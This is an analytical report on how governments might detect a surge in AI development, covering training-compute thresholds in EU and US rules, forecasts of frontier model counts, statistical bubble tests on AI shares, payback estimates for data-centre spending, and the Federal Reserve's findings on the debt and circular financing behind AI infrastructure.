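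Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that direct tests of capabilities often come too late. Developers may discover what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even after its release, but they know the compute budget beforehand. He expects thresholds to affect only a few companies, each with one or two frontier runs a year, and the paperwork to be a tiny part of each run's cost. He also recommends raising the thresholds over time.

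Verification is harder than Heim and Koessler's list suggests. A regulator can check a declared run against the developer's records and electricity use, but to check an undeclared run it must first learn that the run exists, and satellite pictures can't show that.

The other weakness is that Belfield wrote in September 2024, when nobody had yet carried out a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports two public models above that level and about 30 above 10²⁵ as of April 2025, and forecasts the numbers up to 2028.

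They began with the world's total AI compute. One published analysis had it growing 3.4-fold a year, while the compute used for training had historically grown 6.3-fold. Kumar and Manning gave the first figure three times the weight of the second, which yields 4.1-fold. They assumed that 40% of all compute would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. Then they divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, about 90% of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest one, and earlier years followed a similar pattern. The largest single model could take anywhere from 5% to 50% of the year's total. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values, and obtained these median totals:

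| Threshold | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | 90% interval for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 | 45–148 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 | 9–56 |

When Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020–2023, all the real counts fell within its 90% intervals, though they had fitted the model to data from the same period. For 2024, which they left out of the fit, the method gave 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI had found 24. This test wasn't fully independent either, because they set the size of that year's largest model by hand.

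The forecast may well be too low. It relies on a database of notable models, which leaves out some less prominent ones. Epoch AI also counted six new models above 10²⁵ FLOP in the two months before mid-April 2025. At that pace, the total would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, within the forecast's 90% interval of 32 to 64 but well above its median. Some of the 165 models in the forecast would never reach the EU market, though, so the AI Office would not have to deal with all of them.

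A regulator could keep the number of models covered from growing by tying the threshold to the training compute of the largest model so far. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of that level from 2025 to 2028. A steady count would suit a regulator with a fixed number of staff, but it would be almost useless for detecting a surge, because it would stay the same if every developer scaled up tenfold. A fixed threshold works better for detecting a surge because more models cross it as developers scale up.

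Thresholds can also become too high. One estimate is that better algorithms make training three times more efficient each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with less than 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below even the EU's threshold. The Commission can raise or lower its threshold, but the FRONTIER Act would allow the government only to raise the American one, even though the Act tells officials to take algorithmic efficiency into account.

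### Compute spent after pretraining

Thresholds worked best when nearly all of a model's compute went into pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Developers now put a good deal of compute into later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. A "reasoning" model also uses more compute each time it answers, because it works through long intermediate steps first.

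Caputo argued in early 2025 that pretraining might be reaching its limits, partly for lack of good data, while reasoning models kept improving. He acknowledged that others disagreed about the limits, but his point about the law holds either way. A regulator who knows only the size of the pretraining run can no longer predict the model's capabilities very well.

The EU's rule and the federal bills partly solve this by counting reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, but that makes the counting harder. Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts, which is the same operation as answering a user. Synthetic data raises a similar problem, and some in the industry object that they cannot isolate the compute used to generate the part that ends up in the final training mix.

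None of these rules counts the compute that a finished model uses to answer questions. Caputo thinks the EU's phrase about cumulative training compute would have to be read quite broadly to include it. If a developer with 10²⁶ FLOP used all of it to train one model, the model would reach ten times the EU's threshold. The developer could instead use 6 × 10²⁴ for pretraining, 3 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning, and the remaining 91% to let the model think longer when it answers customers. It would have bought just as many chips, but the model would stay under the threshold and nobody would have to notify the Commission, even if the model performed as well as a larger one.

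How much investment escapes in this way is uncertain. Kumar and Manning assumed that 40% of AI compute went into training in 2024, but they cite another model that puts the share at 90%. If the lower figure is closer to the truth, most of the money in a boom could go into experiments and serving users, and reports on training would cover only a small part of it.

Rules based on clusters or power demand do not have this problem, since 50,000 chips count the same whatever they are doing. But these rules would also flag a cluster that only answers customers' questions. To close some of the gap, Belfield proposed that the largest data centres send regular, anonymised usage reports to an auditor. In one version, randomly chosen chips would receive cryptographic challenges, and a chip that failed to reply in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the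 chip was in use but not what it was computing, so a late reply would be a reason to ask the owner for records.

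## Tests for a bubble in AI shares and spending

Reports and satellite images can show how much compute companies are adding, but not whether it will earn enough to justify the cost. Two kinds of economic test might help. Price tests check whether shares are rising in a pattern that ordinary trading rarely produces. Payback tests compare the cost of AI infrastructure with the income it could plausibly earn.

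### How a price test works

A well-known price test comes from Phillips, Shi and Yu (2015), in *Testing for multiple bubbles*. Phillips and colleagues see such tests as a possible warning system for central banks and regulators, who could run them on current data. The test starts from a regression, which Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, write in this form:

Δyₜ = α + β yₜ₋₁ + Σ ψⱼ Δyₜ₋ⱼ + εₜ

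Here yₜ is the price in period t, Δyₜ is its change since the previous period, the ψ terms allow for short-term momentum, and εₜ is noise. The test is whether β is positive. Share prices usually behave roughly like a random walk, in which the current price doesn't help predict the next change, so β is close to zero. If β is positive, a higher price tends to produce a larger rise, a pattern economists call explosive. With weekly data and a β of 0.01, a $100 share tends to gain $1 a week and a $200 share $2, so the price doubles about every 70 weeks.

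The test looks for a positive β over many different stretches of data:

1. Pick a date, and estimate the regression on every window of data that ends on that date, from the shortest window allowed to the one that goes back to the beginning.
2. For each window, divide the estimate of β by its standard error, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. Keep the largest result.
3. Compare it with a critical value, a level that the largest result would rarely exceed if β were really zero.
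4. Move on to the next date and repeat. The bubble starts on the first date when the result is above the critical value, and ends when it falls back below.

An older version of the test, by Phillips, Wu and Yu, starts every window at the first observation. A crash early in the data then pulls down the estimate of β in all later windows, which can hide a second bubble. A test with flexible starting points can leave that crash out. In the history of the S&P 500, the flexible test found the well-known episodes, while the older one found far fewer.

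Neither version of the test shows whether an explosive price is justified. If a company's true value grew by 1% a week, its share price would give the same β of 0.01 as a bubble. This matters for AI because some of the companies have had very high sales. Nvidia reported revenue of $81.6 billion for the first quarter of its 2027 financial year, including $75.2 billion from data centres. Wang and Chen therefore suggest running the test on the ratio of price to sales, or on the gap between the price and an estimate of the company's value, as well as on the price.

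### What the price tests find in AI shares

Two of the flexible test's inventors have applied it to the AI boom. Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025), in *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, studied the Nasdaq stock market and the "Magnificent Seven" (Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla) from January 2017 to January 2025. They found bubbles in the Nasdaq and in all seven shares over the whole period, and in all but Apple after December 2022. But most estimates were close to the boundary between ordinary and explosive growth. Their follow-up, *From Innovation to Speculation* (2026), still finds exuberance in most of the seven, concentrated in a few companies such as Nvidia.

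Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, get a much narrower result. They modified the older test, not the flexible one, so their method allows for only one bubble per share. Their first change was to let volatility, the typical size of price swings, vary over time and to recalculate the critical values to match. The older test assumes that volatility is constant, but AI shares go through calm and volatile periods, and the test can falsely indicate a bubble during a volatile period.

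The second change is to use different thresholds for the start and end of a bubble. With 1,000 daily prices, a bubble starts when the test statistic rises above 0.69 and ends when it falls below 3.45. The end threshold is higher because the statistic normally becomes very large during a real bubble, so even a fall to 3.45 suggests that the bubble is over. As a result, a weak episode can meet the condition for ending almost as soon as it starts. The older test uses about 0.02 for both thresholds, which probably helps explain why it flags so many shares.

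Sarkar and Wells tested twelve large technology and chip companies using data up to 2026. The Basele results in this table cover December 2022 to January 2025.

| Share | Sarkar and Wells | Basele and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Bubble from October 2025, still running | Bubble |
| TSMC | Bubble from September 2025, still running | Not tested |
| Micron | Bubble from October 2025, still running | Not tested |
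| Nvidia | Bubble from November 2023 to September 2024 | Bubble |
| Broadcom, Palantir, ASML | Short-lived episodes | Not tested |
| Meta | One short-lived episode | Bubble |
| Tesla | Bubble from June 2020 to March 2021 | Bubble |
| Microsoft, Amazon | No sustained bubble | Bubble |
| Apple | No sustained bubble | No bubble |
| Nasdaq index | No bubble from 2020 to 2026 | Bubble |

Some of Sarkar and Wells's charts date the Nvidia bubble from January to August 2024 instead.

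The two studies clearly agree only about Nvidia and Apple in the period they both cover. Nobody knows the correct answer, so it is hard to say which study is right. Sarkar and Wells think the older test must be wrong because it flags eleven of their twelve shares in 2022–2026, which they consider economically implausible. I don't find that argument convincing, since a boom can affect a whole sector at once. Better evidence for their method is that it outperforms the older test in simulations, where they know the true dates. But they did not compare their method with the flexible test that Basele and colleagues used.

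The evidence for bubbles is also weaker than it may appear from the table. Sarkar and Wells use a critical value that a share with no bubble would exceed about one time in ten. In the test of the whole 2022–2026 period, six of the twelve shares exceeded it, compared with about one expected by chance. However, AI shares tend to move together, so the six results are not independent. Only Micron's 95% confidence interval was entirely in the explosive range.

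A bubble can also end in this test without a crash. Nvidia's share price reached about $147 in November 2024, two months after the bubble had ended according to the test. Earnings were still strong, but the price had stopped accelerating in the way the test detects.

### Whether the income can repay the outlay

Payback tests ignore share prices and ask how much revenue AI infrastructure must bring in. Wang and Chen give a simple condition for each year:

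AI revenue ≥ capex ÷ L + running costs + r × K

L is the useful life of the equipment in years, so capex ÷ L is the part of its cost that each year's revenue must cover. K is the capital invested, and r is the return investors require on it. Running costs include power, cooling, staff and maintenance.

Suppose that companies spend $700 billion on capex, close to what the four largest hyperscalers expect to spend in 2026. Assume running costs of $100 billion a year and a required return of 10%, or $70 billion. If the equipment lasts five years, the revenue needed is:

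$140 billion + $100 billion + $70 billion = $310 billion a year

If the equipment lasts only three years, the first term rises to $233 billion and the total to $403 billion. Raising the required return from 10% to 12% would add just $14 billion, so the equipment's lifetime matters much more than the exact return.

These sums cover a single year's capital spending. If companies spent $700 billion every year and the equipment lasted five years, they would eventually have five years' worth of purchases in use. Depreciation would be $700 billion a year, running costs $500 billion, and the return on the equipment's remaining value about $210 billion. To cover these, companies would need about $1.4 trillion of revenue a year.

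On the other hand, applying one lifetime to all the spending is too pessimistic. In Van Nieuwerburgh's example of a training campus, computing equipment makes up about 68% of the cost, and the building and power infrastructure make up the rest. If I assume the building and power infrastructure last 20 years, the revenue needed for one year's $700 billion of spending is about $277 billion with five-year chips and $340 billion with three-year chips.

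How long AI chips will last is uncertain, and Wang and Chen offer no measurements. A chip can keep working long after it has stopped being competitive. The owner of an Nvidia H100 from 2022 may have to compete with companies whose newer chips cost less than a quarter as much for the same speed, according to the Federal Reserve prices given earlier. Newer chips may also use less power for the same work, and at some point the old chip no longer earns enough to cover its electricity bill.

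When customers can't get enough new chips, they will keep paying for old ones. Wang and Chen warn that such shortages can be misleading, because customers may order twice to secure a delivery and then cancel when supply improves.

Company accounts don't show how long the equipment will actually last, because companies use their own estimates of its lifetime. $700 billion of servers and networking equipment would depreciate by $117 billion a year over Alphabet's estimate of about six years, or by $233 billion a year over three. If companies assumed six years but the equipment lasted only three, the industry's reported profits would be $117 billion a year too high until companies wrote down the value of their old chips.

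AI revenue is also hard to measure, because companies rarely report it separately from the rest of their cloud or software business. Some of it may be circular. For example, if a chip maker invests in an AI developer that uses the money to buy its chips, the chip maker records a sale even though no outside customer has paid.

### Gartner's estimate of the shortfall

In October, the research firm Gartner (2026) estimated whether AI spending across the whole industry would pay for itself. Gartner expects global AI capital spending of $7.5 trillion from 2025 through 2030, according to *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026). Data centre owners would need $8.5 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to cover announced spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return. Gartner expects them to receive at most $3.6 trillion, which leaves a gap of $4.9 trillion.

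The gap depends heavily on the share of customers' AI spending that reaches data centre owners. Gartner puts this share at 30% at most, with the rest going to companies that sell models, applications and services. If the 30% applies to the whole period, total AI revenue would be about $12 trillion, and owners would need about 70% of it to reach their target. Hong also reports that AI revenue will reach $4.4 trillion "by 2030". This figure fits the others only if it covers 2030 alone, since 30% of $4.4 trillion is just $1.3 trillion.

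The investment could still pay off after a shortfall in 2030, because owners will have bought much of the equipment only a year or two earlier and it will go on earning money. Gartner thinks the 12% return could arrive at the end of 2032 at the earliest. But it also warns that if spending continues at its current pace, owners may have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure by the end of 2030. A write-down means accepting that an asset is worth less than the accounts say. Specialised cloud companies known as neoclouds are more exposed than hyperscalers, which have other businesses to absorb the losses.

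Wang and Chen reached a milder conclusion in a May 2026 review of existing evidence. They concluded that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They see the greatest risk in highly valued private model developers, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data centre projects. The leading infrastructure suppliers have real revenue and high margins, although their shares could still be too expensive.

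This seems to contradict Sarkar and Wells, who found some of the strongest evidence of bubbles in chip companies. But a price test needs a long series of market prices, which private companies don't have, so it can't cover many of the companies that worry Wang and Chen most. The test could also have correctly detected a bubble in Micron's shares even if Micron is a healthy business.

### How often past run-ups ended in a crash

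The economist Eugene Fama doubts that anyone can identify bubbles reliably. In his Nobel lecture he defined a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", and he argues that nobody has found a statistical method that predicts the decline. His main evidence is that shares that have risen sharply do not, on average, later earn unusually low returns.

*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2019) tested this claim on US industries from 1926 to 2014. It defined a run-up as a return of at least 100% on an industry's shares over two years, both in absolute terms and relative to the market. The return over five years also had to be at least 50%, to exclude recoveries from a slump. Of the 40 run-ups, 21 ended in a crash, defined as a fall of at least 40% from a peak within the next two years.

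Fama was right about average returns. Over the two years after a run-up, the average return was zero, about the same as the market's. But the 21 industries that crashed lost 42% on average, while the other 19 gained 46%.

The probability of a crash rose steeply with the size of the run-up:

| Return over the previous two years | US industries that crashed | Sectors in other countries that crashed |
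|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |
| All industries and periods | 14% | 24% |

The foreign data start in 1985 and include 107 run-ups of at least 100%, so the pattern doesn't depend only on a few famous American crashes. But the 80% figure comes from only 15 cases, and many of the run-ups weren't independent of each other. Four of the 40 American ones were different parts of the dot-com boom, and many of the foreign ones happened at the same time in several countries.

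Greenwood and colleagues also compared the run-ups that crashed with those that did not. Before a crash, volatility had usually increased, companies had issued more new shares, prices had accelerated, and shares in newer companies had risen more than those in older ones. Sales growth did not help predict which American industries would crash, though it helped somewhat abroad, so strong sales at AI companies are only limited reassurance.

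These results are not straightforward to apply to AI because the study measured whole industries with at least ten companies. Nvidia's share price rose from about $18 in January 2023 to $147 in November 2024, far beyond the 150% threshold, but Nvidia is one company, and the Nasdaq took about five years to double. Whether AI has had a run-up of 100% or 150% in two years depends on which companies one counts, and the historical crash rate differs a lot between the two.

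### Why a warning may come too early or too late

Even when Greenwood and colleagues' signal correctly predicted a crash, it came early. In the 21 American cases that crashed, prices peaked on average six months after the run-up reached 100%, and rose another 30% in the meantime. In Germany, the signal for technology shares came 23 months before the peak. A government that acted at the first signal might have looked wrong for nearly two years as prices kept rising.

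Price tests have the same problem. Sarkar and Wells's method dates the start of the 1990s Nasdaq bubble to April 1995, almost five years before the market peaked in March 2000, and the end to September 2000, six months after the peak. In hindsight, these dates describe the bubble reasonably well. But in 1995 an official would have learned only that prices had begun to rise explosively, and in the summer of 2000 the test would still have shown a bubble in progress.

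The reported dates also make the warning look earlier than it would have been. To exclude brief fluctuations, Sarkar and Wells count a bubble only if the statistic stays above the threshold for at least two calendar months, but they date it from the beginning of that period. They date Alphabet's bubble from October 2025, so nobody could have confirmed it before December.

Hindsight also affects which shares researchers test. Sarkar and Wells chose twelve companies that were among the largest in March 2026, and focused on the years after 2020 because prices had soared then. An official in 2022 would not have known that Micron was worth watching. If the official watched 500 shares instead, using a critical value that one share in ten exceeds by chance, about 50 might trigger false alarms. The two-month rule would remove some of these, but probably not all.

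Weak or recent bubbles are especially hard to detect. In Sarkar and Wells's simulations, the test detected 98% of bubbles that began a fifth of the way through the data and ended at the midpoint, but only 64% of those that began at the midpoint and ended 65% of the way through. The estimated dates could also be badly wrong. For one weak type of bubble that ran from 50% to 65% of the way through the data, the average estimate was 40% to 44%, which put the end of the bubble before its true beginning. The dates were much more accurate for strong bubbles.

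Some models are designed to predict the turning point itself. Analysts use them to detect prices that grow faster than exponentially while swinging up and down increasingly fast, and to estimate a "critical time" when the growth is most likely to break down. Wang and Chen consider these models useful for monitoring, but note that the results can change with the sample period and that the theory gives a probability of a crash, not a date.

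Fama's objection is therefore only partly right. A sharp run-up does make a crash much more likely, which is useful to a bank supervisor deciding how large a loss lenders should be able to survive, but much less useful to a government deciding when to stop the construction of data centres. The data in these studies end before the fall in AI shares in November 2026, so we can't yet use that fall to judge which test gives the better warnings.

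### What the tests miss about training compute

Neither price tests nor payback tests measure training compute. A price test measures how investors' expectations are changing. Sarkar and Wells found no sustained bubble in Microsoft, Amazon or Meta, three of the four companies whose capital expenditure has grown so quickly. Anyone who used their test to look for a surge in compute would have missed much of the build-out. A share price can also rise explosively and collapse without anyone installing chips or switching them off.

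Payback tests start from capital expenditure, so they are closer to the physical investment, but they do not distinguish between uses of a chip, such as training and inference. Gartner forecast in November 2026 that worldwide spending on AI-optimised servers would rise from $528 billion in 2026 to $957 billion in 2027, and attributed the growth in infrastructure spending to both training and inference.

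The results can mislead people who fear the models themselves, because a profitable build-out would worry them more than an unprofitable one. A developer could pass both tests while using its profits to make each training run ten times as large as the last. A struggling developer with half-empty data centres would fail the payback test even if it had stopped training new models.

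## The Federal Reserve and the debt behind AI data centres

If AI infrastructure fails to earn back its cost, the damage depends on how it was financed. Shareholders bear their own losses, but a borrower that can't repay can also put its lenders in financial trouble, and lenders in trouble stop lending to customers who had nothing to do with AI. Central banks therefore pay particular attention to the debt behind a boom.

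The US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), examined the debt behind AI data centres in its *Financial Stability Report* of 13 November 2026. None of the previous five editions of the twice-yearly report had a section on how companies finance data centres, according to *Fed’s first close look at AI buildout finds $3 trillion of commitments* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

### What the Fed measured

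By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt that year for what the Fed calls advanced computing, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. If the 2026 figure covers ten months, the full-year total at the same pace would be about $816 billion, or growth of roughly 85% a year since 2023. Advanced computing now accounts for about 31% of the debt issued by non-financial companies with investment-grade ratings (the safer borrowers), up from less than 6%. The Fed estimates that more than $1.1 trillion of public debt of this kind is outstanding. That excludes private loans, for which nobody has a reliable total.

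The Fed also looked at seven large firms: Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, expected their debt to exceed $800 billion by the end of the year. He gave the figure three days after the report came out, in a Milan speech titled *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*.

Their off-balance-sheet commitments are far larger. These are obligations, such as future leases or guarantees, that a firm does not record as debt. According to Lichtenberg, the Fed counts more than $1 trillion in leases that have not yet started, and more than $2 trillion in take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for an agreed quantity even if it doesn't use it. A residual value guarantee is a promise to make up the difference if an asset later sells for less than an agreed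 price. The leases are missing from the debt figures because US accounting rules put a lease on the balance sheet only when the asset is ready for use, according to Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt*.

It would be wrong to add the $3 trillion in commitments to the $800 billion and call the sum debt. The Fed notes that the commitments are undiscounted, so a dollar due in 2040 counts as much as one due tomorrow. A lease of $1 billion a year for 15 years adds $15 billion to the commitments, but at an interest rate of 6% it is worth about $9.7 billion today. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the commitments total from the seven firms' filings and found that most of it is the firms' own leases and orders, while guarantees for other companies make up only about 4%.

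The $3 trillion is therefore a poor measure of what lenders could lose, but it may indicate fairly well how much compute is on the way, since much of it consists of promises to take buildings, power and chips that do not yet appear in capital expenditure. A similar count by the European Central Bank, covering the same seven firms and Anthropic, came to $4.5 trillion, 287% more than in 2025. Anthropic probably doesn't account for the whole difference from the Fed's total, so the two banks may also count different things. But commitments that nearly quadruple in a year strongly suggest that the build-out will continue for a while, whatever happens to new lending.

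Banks could lose money if the projects failed. The largest US bank holding companies have close to $1 trillion of AI-related exposure, spread across large technology firms, data centre developers, companies set up to own a single computing project, private credit funds and utilities, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Much of that may be fairly safe. The riskier debt of data centre developers is mostly held by high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders, but banks lend to these investors too. US bank lending to non-bank financial companies of all kinds had already reached $2.3 trillion by the spring of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Stability Report Warns About Risks From Private Credit and Stablecoins*.

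For the same report, the New York Fed asked 23 contacts at banks, investment funds and advisory firms what risks they saw to the financial system. Twenty of them (87%) named AI, up from 50% in the spring. AI had only begun to appear among the concerns a year earlier, in the survey that ABA Banking Journal's *Fed* (2025) describes. The size of the jump is imprecise because each person in so small a survey counts for more than four percentage points. The answers also combine different fears. Schroeder (2026), in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*, reports that the contacts were worried about cyberattacks as well as complex financing and disappointing earnings.

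Finally, the Fed compared the hyperscalers' total capital spending and borrowing since 2020 with those of telecom firms from 1995 onward. Barr said the hyperscalers had not yet overtaken the telecom firms but might soon. The comparison presumably adjusts for the size of the economy or of the firms, because in unadjusted dollars the hyperscalers overtook the telecom firms long ago.

### How circular financing works

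Hyperscalers and chip makers have put more than $100 billion into AI developers and young cloud companies that are also their customers. Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’* quotes Barr calling this a form of circular financing.

Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer. The developer signs a five-year contract to rent computing power from a cloud company for $10 billion a year. The cloud company shows this contract to its lenders, borrows $30 billion, and spends it all on the chip maker's chips. To reassure the lenders, the chip maker guarantees that the chips will still be worth $12 billion if the cloud company has to sell them.

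At this point the chip maker has spent $10 billion and reported $30 billion in sales. The cloud company has a $50 billion order book. No customer outside the circle has paid anything, and the developer has only enough money for the first year's rent.

If the developer earns enough from its users to pay the rent, everyone does well, and the chip maker has merely helped a good customer get started. Suppose instead that the developer earns too little and stops paying after a year, when the cloud company has repaid $6 billion of its loan and still owes $24 billion. The cloud company goes bankrupt, and its chips sell for only $5 billion because other owners are selling too. The chip maker pays $7 billion under its guarantee and loses its $10 billion stake, for a total loss of $17 billion. The lenders recover $12 billion and lose the other $12 billion.

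Without the guarantee, the lenders would have lost $19 billion. According to Schroeder, the Fed therefore sees both a benefit and a risk in the arrangement. A rich chip maker can absorb losses that would otherwise hit the financial system, but its true exposure may be "substantially larger" than the liabilities on its balance sheet. Cape Fear Advisors cite a real guarantee from Nvidia of up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio, which pays out if a tenant becomes insolvent or fails to pay.

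Circular financing also distorts the figures a government would use to detect a surge. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) notes that it makes the underlying demand for AI hard to gauge. In the example, sales, orders and capital expenditure all rose by tens of billions of dollars because of a single $10 billion investment. But the chips exist, and the developer could train a model on them before the money ran out.

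### Instruments that could slow the lending

The *Financial Stability Report* describes risks and does not set rules. The Fed concluded that the links between AI firms and their lenders "necessitate close monitoring". US authorities have several instruments that go further, but by late November there was no public sign that they had aimed any of them at AI.

The Fed's bluntest tool is the policy rate, the short-term interest rate set by the twelve voting members of the Federal Open Market Committee. A higher rate makes nearly all borrowing more expensive. Barr said that Fed policymakers "do not target levels of financial markets", so the committee is unlikely to raise rates just to cool AI shares. It might still raise them for its usual reason, inflation, since AI demand has pushed up the prices of memory chips and other inputs.

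Most of the other instruments belong to macroprudential policy, the rules for lenders that protect the financial system as a whole. The countercyclical capital buffer is the one designed for booms. When lending grows too fast, the Fed's Board of Governors can require the largest banks to hold extra capital of up to 2.5% of their risk-weighted assets. The Board adopted its policy for the buffer in 2016 and kept the buffer at zero for the next nine years. Policy has lately moved away from requiring more capital, and American Banker's *Fed flags overheated markets as top stability risk* mentions plans in 2026 to let US banks hold less.

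Even the full buffer would barely raise the price of a loan. For a $5 billion loan to a data centre, a bank would need another $125 million from its shareholders. If the shareholders expect a return of 12% and the bank could otherwise borrow the money at 4%, the extra cost is $10 million a year, or 0.2% of the loan. The buffer would also apply to loans to farmers and shopkeepers. Switzerland has used a version that covers only mortgages. A similar rule for computing loans would spare those other borrowers, but the US would have to write it first.

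A 2018 Fed rule already limits a very large bank's exposure to any one company, including an AI company, to 25% of the bank's tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money. But the limit applies to each company separately, and the danger in AI lending is that many companies fail together. A bank with $200 billion of tier 1 capital could lend $50 billion to each of the seven firms in the Fed's count, or $350 billion in all, without breaking the rule.

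One provision of the rule might matter for circular financing. When a bank's exposures are large enough, it has to consider whether two borrowers depend on each other economically and, if they do, treat them as a single borrower. They might do so, for instance, because one gets at least half its revenue from the other. In the example above, a bank might have to combine its loans to the developer and the cloud company. Supervisors could insist on a strict reading of this provision without any new law.

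They could also issue guidance, which tells banks what supervisors consider prudent. In 2013, the Fed and the two other federal bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, warned banks about loans that left a company with debts above six times its annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Large banks cut back, but non-bank lenders took over some of the business, partly with money borrowed from banks. The two other regulators withdrew the guidance in December 2025. Similar guidance on data centre loans would probably shift some of that lending to non-banks too.

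Stress tests look more promising. Each year the Fed's Board designs a hypothetical recession, calculates what large banks would lose in it, and uses the result to set how much capital they must hold. The Board could choose a scenario in which AI shares collapse, chips lose most of their resale value, and developers, cloud companies and private credit funds default together. Only banks with many loans to these borrowers would then need more capital. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Fed, said in November that its staff had started to model AI scenarios, from a growth boom to a disappointment, but this modelling is not yet a test that banks have to pass.

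The Fed has least control over what technology firms disclose. The Securities and Exchange Commission decides what listed companies must publish, and a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting rules. Much of the information is already in public filings, which Cape Fear Advisors used to reconstruct the $3 trillion figure. A better rule would require firms to list the start dates of their leases and the companies whose debts they guarantee. If firms also had to list megawatts, a government could see new computing capacity early, often before builders had cleared the land. The rule would slow lending only if investors disliked what the firms disclosed.

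The consultancy Continuum Economics calls US financial stability tools "fragmented". That seems fair for AI lending, because bank supervisors, securities regulators and accountants each control part of it, and much of the riskiest debt lies outside the banks.

### Whether tighter credit would reach the data centres

The main objection to this is that the biggest builders hardly need lenders. Their strong cash flow limited how much they had to borrow, at least until 2026, according to the Fed's report as summarised in 第一财经's *美联储发布重磅报告* (2026). The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026) reports that John Williams, president of the New York Fed, said in the summer that high-earning companies were managing the extra borrowing and that he was not so worried about the leverage "right now".

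Higher interest rates would also hurt other borrowers more than AI data centres. Under the assumptions of the earlier payback example with five-year chips, Van Nieuwerburgh's $8.2 billion training campus must bring in about $3.24 billion a year. If the required return rises from 10% to 11%, the campus needs another $82 million a year, or 2.5% more. A one-point rise in mortgage rates, from 6% to 7%, raises the monthly payment on a 30-year, $400,000 mortgage by 11%, from $2,398 to $2,661.

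Higher interest rates affect data centres less than housing, mostly because chips wear out quickly. A data centre's owner has to recover the cost of the chips within a few years, so interest is a small part of the bill. A home buyer pays for a house slowly, and the early payments are mostly interest. If a central bank raised rates enough to make data centres unprofitable, it would stop most house building long before that point.

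This objection was stronger a year ago, before the four largest hyperscalers' free cash flow fell to $62 billion. If they raised their capital spending from about $730 billion in 2026 to the $1 trillion that Fitzgerald thinks likely in 2027, and earned no more than they do now, they would have to find roughly $210 billion elsewhere. Higher profits would reduce that sum, and the firms could cover part of it with cash they now pay out to shareholders. But a growing share of each further expansion would depend on outside investors and lenders.

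Smaller companies already depend on borrowing. *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (Richter, 2026) quotes Barr as saying that the cost of capital had risen significantly for weaker firms, which were turning to more complex loans backed by assets. *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk* (iAfrica) reports that some lenders have become reluctant to take on more AI debt since the recent fall in share prices, and that companies have shelved some planned bond sales. The rating agency Moody's has warned that weaker borrowers may struggle to refinance loans that fall due between 2027 and 2029. Being refused a loan would hurt these firms much more than paying an extra percentage point of interest.

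The Federal Reserve also has some influence over private lenders. They base their loan rates on market interest rates, so a higher policy rate affects them even where bank rules don't. Many also borrow from banks, so a supervisor who made those credit lines more expensive would raise the private lenders' funding costs.

Tighter credit could slow part of the build-out, but the effect on training compute would be uneven. Alphabet and Meta train models in data centres that they can fund largely with their own money. OpenAI has a $300 billion contract with Oracle, a much more indebted company. A credit squeeze would hit OpenAI's arrangement with Oracle first, and Alphabet or Meta might then buy the spare chips at a discount. Total training compute might therefore fall much less than the number of developers able to compete at the frontier.

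Restricting new loans would also take time to have an effect. Firms that have signed leases and take-or-pay contracts must pay whether or not new credit is available, so they have a strong incentive to take the capacity. A restriction in 2027 would mainly affect data centres due to open a year or more later.

### Restraining a boom or cleaning up afterwards

Economists have argued for decades about whether a central bank should try to restrain a boom. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed from 1987 to 2006, thought the Fed could not identify a bubble with confidence, and that a rate rise large enough to deflate one would damage the whole economy. He thought it should instead wait and cut rates after a crash. Those who agreed with him could point to the Fed's campaign against share speculation in 1928–29, which ended in the Great Crash.

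The dot-com crash seemed to support Greenspan's approach. The Fed cut its rate from 6.5% at the start of 2001 to 1% by the middle of 2003, and the recession was mild. But critics argue that the low rates fuelled the housing boom, whose end in 2007–08 did far more damage than the dot-com crash.

The usual explanation for the difference is debt. The dot-com losses fell mainly on shareholders, while the housing losses fell on banks and other lenders that had borrowed heavily. Advocates of early action therefore need to show that enough borrowed money depends on AI shares, not that the shares are overpriced.

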